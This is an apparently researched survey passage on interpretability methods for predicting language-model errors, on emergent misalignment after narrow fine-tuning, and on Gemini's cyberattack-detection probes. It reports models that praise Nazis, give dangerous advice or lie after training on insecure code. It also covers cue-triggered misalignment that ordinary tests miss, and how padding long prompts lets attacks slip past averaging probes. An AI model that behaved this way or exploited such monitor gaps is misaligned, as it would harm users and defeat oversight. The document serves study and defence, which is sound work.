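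Knowing the location of the causal variables was not enough by itself, since a correctness probe trained there scored only 0.693 on the lira prompts. Counterfactual simulation also needed a rule for extracting "yes" or "no" from the model's text. When it compared the probabilities of the output tokens instead, it scored 0.624, no better than confidence.

The researchers tested each method on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This balance does not affect the AUC-ROC, but wrong answers would be rarer in practice. A predictor with an AUC-ROC of about 0.86 might catch 80% of the errors while also flagging 25% of the right answers. If 9% of answers are wrong, as with the lira prompts, it would flag 30% of all answers, and only about a quarter of those would be wrong.

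### Five tasks and ten changes

The other four tasks vary in how much researchers know about the mechanism. In the name task, the model reads that William and Elizabeth were at school and that William gave a computer to someone, and it must name the recipient. The causal variable is whether the right name comes first or second. In the city task, the model names the country a city is in, and the variable is that country. The multiple-choice task uses MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the variable is the position of the chosen option. In the last task, the system prompt tells the model to pretend it knows nothing about Harry Potter, and a user then asks which book a passage comes from. The right response is to withhold the information, and the variable is whether the model refuses.

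The table gives the AUC-ROC for each change to the prompts. The confidence column shows the best of four versions, which differ in the tokens they include and in the temperature.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: lira sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Prices: typos | 96% → 80% | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
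| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Names: reworded | 98% → 71% | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
| Cities: another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities: different examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exam: options renamed | 65% → 60% | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| Exam: misleading option added | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
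| Harry Potter: longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, though some of its leads were small. With typos, it beat value probing by 0.005, while its standard deviation across three splits of the data was 0.05. It averaged 0.86 over all ten changes, compared with 0.72 for the best single version of the earlier methods, a gain that Huang and colleagues report as 13.84%. The gain is about 0.10 over the best version of confidence for each change, which a developer could not have picked in advance.

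The name task shows why a probe's location matters. Probes at many layers and tokens could predict errors on English names, but only a few still could on the names of ancient Chinese poets, and these were mostly at the places where interventions changed the model's answer.

### Where confidence does as well or better

Confidence predicted errors best on the longer Harry Potter passages, with an AUC-ROC of 0.931 compared with 0.860 for counterfactual simulation. But the same version of confidence scored 0.491 when the researchers reworded the request, so a developer would need to know when to trust it. On the unchanged exam questions, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. When the options were labeled Alfa and Bravo instead of A and B, the two methods were almost equal, and the last-token probe was slightly better than both.

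Confidence also did well when the change was small. In one version of the city task, the prompt begins with two worked examples, and the researchers chose both from a single country. With Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation scored 0.933 and 0.932. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and confidence to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931. (The main results list this case with an accuracy of 78%, which the detailed results give for Panama.)

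Incomplete knowledge of the mechanism limits the method on the exam questions. Researchers know something about how the model turns a chosen option into a letter, but not how it solves each problem in algebra or international law. If the model makes an algebra mistake, chooses the second option and clearly encodes "second", transplanting that variable into the known prompts will still produce the expected letter. The method can therefore detect confusion about the format but may miss an error made earlier in the computation.

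Across locations in the model, higher interchange intervention accuracy usually went with better error prediction. However, some variables in early layers strongly affected the output but were poor predictors of errors. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether its final answer is right or wrong.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies the method to a model that judges whether a program is correct. The causal variable is the model's verdict, "yes" or "no". The researchers look for it at the last token of the prompt. The paper notes that interchange intervention accuracy measures whether the activations control the verdict, not whether the verdict is right.

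To use the method, researchers also have to propose the algorithm and have a way to find its variables. Distributed alignment search looks only for variables that lie along straight directions in activation space, so it may miss one encoded in a curved or more complicated form. Automated methods can propose variables, but researchers still have to test them with interventions.

### Whether it is easier to run the model

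*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from 2022, questions whether studying internals can give useful predictions at all. It argues that advanced AI systems, like ecosystems, are probably computationally irreducible, meaning that no simplified model can predict their future state without going through the intervening steps. An astronomer can calculate the Earth's position millions of years from now without simulating every day in between, but nobody can do the same for the species in a forest. If AI systems are like the forest, the most efficient way to learn what one will do in a known environment is to run it there. In an unknown environment, only coarse predictions about a few aspects of its behaviour have a realistic chance of being right.

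Commenters on the essay replied that coarse predictions may be enough for safety. Someone who understands roughly how AlphaZero, a chess-playing program, works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict each of its moves without running it. Others objected that predictability is a matter of degree. Chemists make good predictions about new cases with simplified models, and experiments on neural networks are unusually easy to repeat.

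Counterfactual simulation still requires running the model. If an answer takes N steps to generate and the method uses k known prompts, it needs about N × k extra steps. For the price task, the researchers generated up to 98 tokens per answer, so using 16 known prompts would take up to about 1,570 steps on top of the 98 needed to generate the answer. They did not run the method on a 70-billion-weight Llama model because it would have taken too much computation.

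Counterfactual simulation is meant to estimate whether an answer is right when no label exists, which the objection overlooks. Running the model shows only what it answers, and more runs on the same prompt don't supply the missing label. A stronger criticism is that Huang and colleagues didn't compare the method with other uses of the same amount of computation. For example, a developer could ask the question in 16 different ways and check how often the answers agree, which requires no knowledge of the mechanism.

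The objection is stronger for predictions of what a model would do on another prompt. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents tools for reading activations, but the tools did not help with such predictions. They built their test with a system called CHIVE, which runs a model on ordinary prompts, picks out unexpected behaviours, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, a model wrote faulty code because a function's parameters had misleading names. A predictor had to judge whether a given edit, such as renaming the parameters, would change the behaviour.

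The activation-reading tools usually identified both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but these were already visible in the transcript. The tools almost never identified one as the cause of the other. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (2026), a post about the study, points out that anyone able to run the model could have found the right answers by testing the edits. It argues that activations may be more useful when such a test is hard to build. The tools only read activations, whereas counterfactual simulation changes them and observes the effect.

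Training a model on the results of these experiments worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models of very different sizes to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both models also became better at predicting whether removing a hint from the prompt would change their answer, although they had not been trained on that task.

### Robust and brittle solutions to olympiad problems

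A language model that answers a question correctly may fail when the question is changed slightly. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) describes a competition to predict when this will happen to models that solve olympiad mathematics. Contestants are given a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, and must decide whether the solution is robust or spurious. A solution counts as spurious if the model gets most of the changed versions wrong. Contestants may use the model's weights, activations and output probabilities.

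The organisers planned to use 180 problems, 150 for training and 30 for a hidden test, half of them previously unpublished. With at least eight models, this gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. They planned to leave out cases without a clear label, such as those where a model solves the original problem only some of the time.

Mathematicians produce new versions of a problem by writing its solution as a short program whose inputs can change. One problem gives the lengths of a triangle's sides BC, CA and AB. It asks for the length of a segment BE as a fraction in lowest terms, with the numerator and denominator added together. With sides of 10, 12 and 4, BE is 650/497 and the answer is 1,147. A model that has memorised this answer can't reuse it when the side lengths change, even though the method of solution is the same.

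Such programs need careful checking, because an error in one can make a robust model look brittle. The sample program for this problem is limited to fractions with denominators below 1,000. If AB is 3 instead of 4, which the stated limits allow, BE is 1250/1781, so the program gives the wrong answer.

Other changes reword the problem, rename its variables, add irrelevant information or typos, or move the same mathematics to a different subject. Experts also write versions that exploit unstated assumptions and versions that have no solution. Štefánik and colleagues give examples from a few problems:

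| Model | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | No solution | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Expert edit | 70% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | Reworded | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typos | 60% | 30% |

Each row covers a single problem, and the organisers chose the examples to show that drops occur. The percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten attempts per version. With so few attempts, a fall from 60% to 30% could easily be due to chance.

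The organisers tested two baselines on a small model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A probe on the activations at the last token of the problem was right 58.4% of the time (±7.5 points), barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier that used signs of the model's confidence during its reasoning was right 69.2% of the time (±10.1 points). Both figures come from a sample of the validation data, not the hidden test. The organisers had scheduled the final ranking for December 1, 2026 and a workshop for December 11, but no final results appeared to be public in early December.

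One entry raises doubts about what the competition measures, because a method like it could score well without identifying how the model reached its answer. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) finds that robustness depends largely on the problem. Its method uses linear probes to estimate a problem's difficulty from the model's activations before the model starts to answer, then compares the estimate with a threshold for that model. The method needs no robustness labels for training, and it takes only one pass through the problem, which helps it meet the final test's limit of 160 seconds per case on a single graphics processor.

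The same paper reports that one change determines most of the competition's labels, namely adding a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem. A "spurious" label may therefore often mean that a model failed to detect a contradiction, not that it solved the original problem through a shortcut. On MATH, an older collection of competition problems, most labels depend on moving the problem to a different subject, and predictors trained on MATH did not transfer to the competition.

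### Errors that contradict the model's activations

Language models sometimes answer wrongly even though the right answer is present in their activations. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) studied this with in-context binding, the task of keeping track of which facts in a prompt belong together. Each prompt listed eight entities with one action each, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one entity's action. Every prompt used newly drawn pairs, so a model could not answer from memory.

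They tested 16 public models with between 410 million and 14 billion weights. For each model, they trained a probe on a third of the prompts, used another third to choose which layer to probe, and tested the probe on the rest. Fourteen models made enough errors to analyse. On the prompts these models got wrong, the probe found the right action about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight actions. The rate varied widely between models and reached 65% for one.

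The probe might have detected only which actions appeared in the prompt, or which came last. To check this, the researchers kept the list fixed and changed only the entity in the question. In 15 of the 16 models, the probe's answer matched the question more often than chance, so the probe was using some information about the requested pair.

A disagreement between the probe and the model's output can therefore be a warning sign. Ravulapalli and colleagues combined it with the probe's confidence:

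score = confidence of the probe × (+1 if it agrees with the output, −1 if it does not)

If the probe is 90% confident in a different action, the score is −0.9 and the output is probably wrong. The score's average AUC-ROC for detecting errors was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence and 0.065 higher than that of agreement between 16 sampled answers. The gain over entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability across the possible actions, was 0.025 and could have been due to chance. The probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's at detecting errors, because the probe is often confidently right when the output is wrong.

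The score also kept its advantage on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers trained the probes once for six models, then changed the words, the distracting text or its length. The score beat the model's confidence for all six models under each change, by 0.100 on average, and for five of the six when they combined two changes.

They then used the probe's answer to correct the output. When the model's action differed from the probe's, they shifted the activations from the average for the model's action towards the average for the probe's. This raised accuracy in all eight models they tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average and by up to 43. A random shift of the same size corrected far fewer errors. The method can be used without knowing the right answer, but it also makes some correct outputs wrong. Depending on the model, 64% to 97% of the right answers stayed right.

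The repair depends on shifting the activations at a location that controls the output. In a separate replication that used a fixed location, the repair corrected at most 19% of the errors in four small models. Even shifting the activations towards the known right answer corrected only 13% to 38% of the errors. A probe can therefore find the right answer at a location where changing the activations has little effect on the output.

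Most of these models are small and several are old. The largest, Qwen2.5-14B, answered 97.9% of the prompts correctly, so it made too few errors to measure how often the right action was still readable. The prompts were artificial and every answer was a single token, so the method may not carry over to mistakes in long documents or longer answers.

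## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour elsewhere

Error predictors assume a fixed model, but developers often fine-tune a language model on a few thousand examples of one task. This training alters weights that the model uses for every request, so its behaviour can change on prompts very different from the examples. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data makes a model behave harmfully across many subjects.

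### Insecure code and harmful answers

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world. The model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts.

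A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the choice of questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance.

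Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither these models nor models trained on secure code became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching purpose explains the assistant's reply without implying malicious intent. This control does not work equally well in every model. When Nadaf trained the smaller Qwen2.5-14B on each dataset separately, it gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after the ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the teaching version.

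The effect was hard to predict from a description of the training data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, point out that people would describe the task as producing insecure code and the result as being generally evil. Both "write insecure code" and "harm the user" fit the training examples, so the data don't determine how the model behaves on other tasks. Reading the code would not have helped either, since the teaching version contains the same code.

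Later results were even less intuitive. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

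### One line for several models

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that when a model learns a bad behaviour in one subject, the amount that appears in another often follows a line like the one that relates image classifiers' accuracy on old and new data. They define a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description can capture, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic".

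They fine-tuned five models with roughly 7 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families. For the unsafe persona, they trained on bad advice about either medicine or extreme sports. They tested the models on both subjects and on cooking, cybersecurity, do-it-yourself and social advice. For sycophancy, they trained on legal or medical questions and also tested on finance, security and sports. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate, the length of training and several other settings. Another language model judged what share of the answers showed the persona.

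The only predictor is the share of such answers in the training subject. As in the work on image classifiers, the researchers applied the probit to both shares and fitted a line, with intercept α and slope β, for each pair of subjects. They computed each share as (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), where k of the n answers showed the persona, because the probit of 0 or 1 is infinite.

Across all five models, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in each of the 14 pairs in the main comparison. When the models were trained on medicine and tested on do-it-yourself, it accounted for 97%. These fits used data from all five models, so the researchers also left out one model at a time and predicted its results from the other four. The median R² for these predictions was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy.

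The lower figure reflects real differences between models. When the training subject was extreme sports and the test subject was medicine, OLMo had a slope of 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. A line fitted to the other models would therefore overestimate how fast OLMo's unsafe medical advice increases as it learns to give unsafe sports advice. The high figure for sycophancy is less impressive because sycophancy was about equally common in the training and test subjects, so predicting no difference between them would also have worked well.

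The line saves little effort as a forecasting tool. Fitting it requires questions from the new subject and judged answers from other models, and anyone who has the questions and the judge can test the new model directly. The line is more useful for finding which training choices limit the spread of a behaviour. For the larger Qwen model, changing the weight decay or using low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how the weights can change, altered the slope by at most 0.13. Settings like these reduced unsafe advice in other subjects mainly by making the model learn less of it in the training subject.

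Training only some of the layers had a larger effect. For the pair medicine and do-it-yourself, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. Training the last layers gave a lower slope in all ten pairs of subjects for unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

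A method with a lower slope can still do more harm. Suppose two methods have the same intercept, α = −0.7, but slopes β of 0.6 and 0.4. If 90% of answers in the training subject are unsafe, the predicted rates elsewhere are 53% and 43%. If only 10% are unsafe, they are 7% and 11%, so the method with the lower slope does worse. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore limit their claim that training later layers helps to models that have learned the behaviour well.

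The researchers do not know why depth matters. They also tried steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. Steering at the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, but the slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

All the subjects in this study involve giving advice, so it does not show that a linear relationship would hold between writing insecure code and praising dictators. A single rate also does not distinguish between kinds of harm. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different mixtures of these behaviours.

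### A toxic persona among two million features

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. They then searched for the features involved in emergent misalignment:

1. Run the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 questions that might draw out harmful answers.
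2. Rank the features by how much their average activation increased, and keep 1,000 candidates.
3. Steer the original model towards each candidate feature, steer the misaligned models away from it, and measure the change in misaligned answers.
4. Read the texts on which the most effective features are active.

Of the ten features that remained, the most effective one responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts meant to get round a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. Steering GPT-4o towards this "toxic persona" feature made it misaligned, and steering misaligned models away from the feature suppressed the behaviour.

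Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas from its original training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice would then strengthen a malicious persona, because that persona makes such outputs more likely. The persona's other behaviours would become more likely too. Consistent with this account, a reasoning model they rewarded for insecure code sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

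The feature also worked as a warning sign. Its activity rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one in the comparison, although the researchers had chosen the feature using many of the same models. A stronger test used mixtures of good and bad data. When 5% of the examples were bad, the feature became more active but the models still gave no misaligned answers. Those answers appeared only when between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad, depending on the subject.

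Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering towards one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. But only a fifth of the features that looked relevant caused misalignment, and the features that increased most in fine-tuning were not the most effective for steering. A developer who relied on the ranking without testing the features could easily pick the wrong ones.

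Wang and colleagues note that their case was easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, had questions that revealed it, and compared models before and after a short period of training. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise its importance.

### Screening data before training

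A persona vector is a simpler way to represent a trait, and it does not require a sparse autoencoder. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. The researcher writes system prompts that ask a model to show a trait, such as evil, and others that ask for the opposite. The model answers the same questions under both, and the vector is the difference between the average activations:

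v = mean activation when showing the trait − mean activation when not showing it

The model should express the trait more strongly when an activation has a larger component along v. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how strongly it then showed the trait. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same tendency for an "evil" vector, with larger shifts after training on evil characters than after training on incorrect advice.

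This measurement requires a fine-tuned model, but Chen and colleagues also devised one that does not. For a prompt x with training answer y, they let the original model write its own answer y′ and compute

score(x, y) = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here a is the average activation over an answer, and v has length 1. If the training answer measures 2.5 along the evil vector and the model's own answer measures 0.5, the score is 2. The training answer is more evil than the model's own, so training on it should push the model towards the trait. Averaging the scores over a dataset flags risky data before training.

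Activations can also help predict which test questions will receive harmful answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the questions alone, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict detailed alignment scores afterwards.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tried to identify the responsible training examples more accurately. They estimate how a concept's activation on a test prompt would change if one training example z counted slightly more:

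influence(z) = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The last factor, ∇L(z), gives the direction of weight change that increases the example's loss fastest. H describes the curvature of the training loss, and f(x) is the activation of the test prompt x along the concept's direction. An ordinary influence function uses the loss on one particular answer instead of f(x), so it tends to find examples that merely share words with that answer.

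To compare the methods, the researchers built datasets in which half the examples were flawed, removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model. Concept influence worked best across all four datasets. Chen and colleagues' score did well when the flawed data were closely related to the trait, as bad medical advice is to evil, but was less reliable for mathematical mistakes. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with concept influence, 142 seconds with Chen and colleagues' method, and 57 seconds with a version of that method that leaves out the model's own answer.

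The version of the filter that needs the least compute did best on a collection of real conversations. Training on the whole collection raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

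False but harmless-looking data are a harder test for persona vectors. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B to assert false versions of 12 news events. For each event, one dataset came from instructions to state the falsehood without admitting it was false, and another came from a coherent story in which it was true. The instruction-based dataset caused more misalignment than the story-based one for 11 of the 12 events. Persona vector scores distinguished both datasets from true statements but were similar for the two, so they did not predict how much misalignment each would cause. A standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset.

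The amount of misalignment depended more on whether the model still represented the true version after training. For the instructed falsehoods, a probe's measure of this had a correlation of 0.96 with misaligned answers. That measure requires the trained model, so it can't be used to screen data before training, but a related measure is available by then. In a separate experiment with wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, the original model's disbelief in the training answers had a correlation above 0.8 with later misalignment in each subject.

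### Blocking a persona during training

Screening removes training examples, which helps when a few of them cause most of the unwanted behaviour. Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which keeps the data and removes an unwanted concept from the model's activations during training. Deleting gender features from a classifier of biographies has a similar aim, but it is done after the classifier has been trained.

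Nadaf tested a version of this idea on Qwen2.5-14B in July 2026. To find the persona directions, Nadaf gave the model identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf kept four main directions for each of four subjects, and these overlapped heavily across subjects, with a score of 0.51 compared with about 0.0008 for random directions.

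If the columns of U are perpendicular persona directions of length 1, the ablation replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − UUᵀh

Nadaf ablated the persona directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers was 27.7% without the ablation, 0.0% with it, and 27.5% when Nadaf removed the same number of random directions instead. Adding the persona directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

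Removing the same directions from the gradient, which determines how the weights change, barely changed the rate (26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the removal). One possible reason is that the weights can already write along the persona directions, so training only has to change the inputs those weights receive. The comparison with the earlier experiment is not exact, because the gradient experiment trained fewer of the model's matrices.

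Timing also mattered. Removing the directions from a model that had already become misaligned eliminated only 36% of its misaligned answers.

The ablation also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was trained to give, and its score for this fell from 0.902 to 0. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can learn a narrow behaviour while the ablation prevents it from spreading. Nadaf adds that the two results are not independent, because both come from the same alignment scores.

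Steering during training can also increase misalignment. Nadaf reports an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-weight model away from a persona during fine-tuning raised misaligned answers from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the steering. The reverse approach adds the "evil" vector during training, so that fine-tuning shifts the weights less in that direction. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that this reduced misalignment by about 95%, but recommends mixing in carefully selected safety examples as the better defence overall.

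Both concept influence and concept ablation depend on finding the right direction in advance. If the direction is wrong, concept influence removes the wrong examples, which a person can at least read and check. Ablating the wrong direction may remove something the model needs, which only tests of its abilities would reveal.

### A new persona or weaker personas

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, question whether a stronger malicious persona fully explains emergent misalignment. They propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent different characters and keep them apart, and they call this damage persona-model collapse.

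In one experiment, models played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and rated 30 moral statements from 0 to 5. Each character rated each statement ten times. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Across four models, a measure of how consistently a character repeated its answers fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code, so most of this loss does not depend on the code being insecure.

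The internal evidence comes from Qwen3-235B, whose activations Costa and Vicente recorded for 1,000 characters. They used the participation ratio to measure how many directions the activations spread across. In the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than in the original model, a drop about seven percentage points larger than after fine-tuning on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two drops was only half a percentage point. Each fine-tuned version came from a single training run, so chance differences between runs could explain a gap of this size.

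If fine-tuning moved every character the same distance in a malicious direction, the participation ratio would not change. The drop is therefore evidence against the simplest persona account, but not against one in which some characters move more than others. The moral ratings also differ from a villain's. The original models rated care and fairness low when they played toxic characters, but most models trained on insecure code still rated both highly.

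The accounts are compatible, and Costa and Vicente propose an experiment that could distinguish between them. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while training it to keep the answers it originally gave in character. If the model still became misaligned while its characters stayed intact, collapse would not be necessary for misalignment. If it stayed aligned, the result would be harder to interpret, because the extra training might have stopped it from learning the harmful behaviour.

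In Nadaf's steering experiment, adding the persona directions to an otherwise unmodified model was enough to cause misalignment. Researchers could also give this steered model the same questionnaire. If its characters remained distinct and consistent, a shift in persona would be enough by itself to cause misalignment.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

The tests described so far mostly use ordinary questions, and a model can pass them but still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt described a user who was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

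They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25.0% when they added an instruction to write each answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples. With the same instruction, the rate was 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

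Some misaligned answers remained even when only 5% of the data were insecure code. This may help explain why OpenAI's toxic persona feature became more active at that level while the usual test still detected no misalignment. The connection is uncertain because the studies used different models and data mixtures.

Further training on good data also gives false reassurance. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code reduced a misaligned model's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% on their test. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations. Its rate of misaligned answers fell almost to zero on the standard questions, but was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, with the Python instruction.

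The teaching version of the insecure-code data, which had seemed harmless, also made GPT-4.1 models give misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. With such prompts, 7.1% of their answers were misaligned, compared with almost none on the standard questions. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

Another defence, inoculation prompting, adds a system prompt during training that makes the bad behaviour expected, such as one telling the model that it is malicious. Training should then be less likely to make the model behave badly without the prompt. This worked on the standard questions, but some harmless system prompts, including one that asked for a direct and honest assistant, still produced misaligned answers. In another experiment, the training prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Telling the model never to do so could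 then trigger the character that the training prompt was meant to suppress.

An ordinary test can miss conditional misalignment simply because it lacks the cue that triggers the behaviour. This differs from evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is probably being tested. Developers who know their training data can write tests that imitate it, but outside evaluators usually can't see the data. Costa and Vicente cite a 2026 study by Mingxuan Li and colleagues as a possible aid. Li and colleagues found that distance from the centre of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicts harmful responses afterwards, but this measure also requires access to the data.

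## Activation probes used on data they were not trained on

A probe can monitor a deployed language model for misuse. It needs little extra computation because the model already computes the activations. But the probe is trained on its own data, so it can fail on new inputs that the model handles well.

### Detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is hard because many harmless requests look similar, such as questions about how a past breach happened or whether some code has security flaws. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, while it processes a prompt. Google DeepMind has since put probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini.

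The simplest design scores every token and takes the average. If x_j stands for the activations at token j and n is the number of tokens,

score = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j

Training adjusts the weights w, and the system flags a prompt whose score exceeds a threshold. The averaging probe uses the mean of the token scores. The attack prompts used in training were mostly short, but the long test prompts could reach about a million tokens, mostly ordinary code. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and all others score −1. The average is 1.75 in a prompt of 200 tokens but very close to −1 in one of 900,000. The averaging probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

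An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight. The weights still add up to 1, so hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens can together take most of it, and this probe missed 87.9% of long attacks. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried a design called MultiMax, which keeps only the highest-scoring token for each of several heads:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

Here y_j is the output of a small network applied to the activations at token j, and v_h represents the pattern head h was trained to detect. Extra text can't dilute this score, but it can add harmless tokens that score highly by chance. One version caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

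The design they selected is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages, so a single stray token is less likely to raise an alarm. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. After about 2,500 attempts, it had found designs similar to MultiMax. The table compares the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify each request:

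| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
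| AlphaEvolve | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

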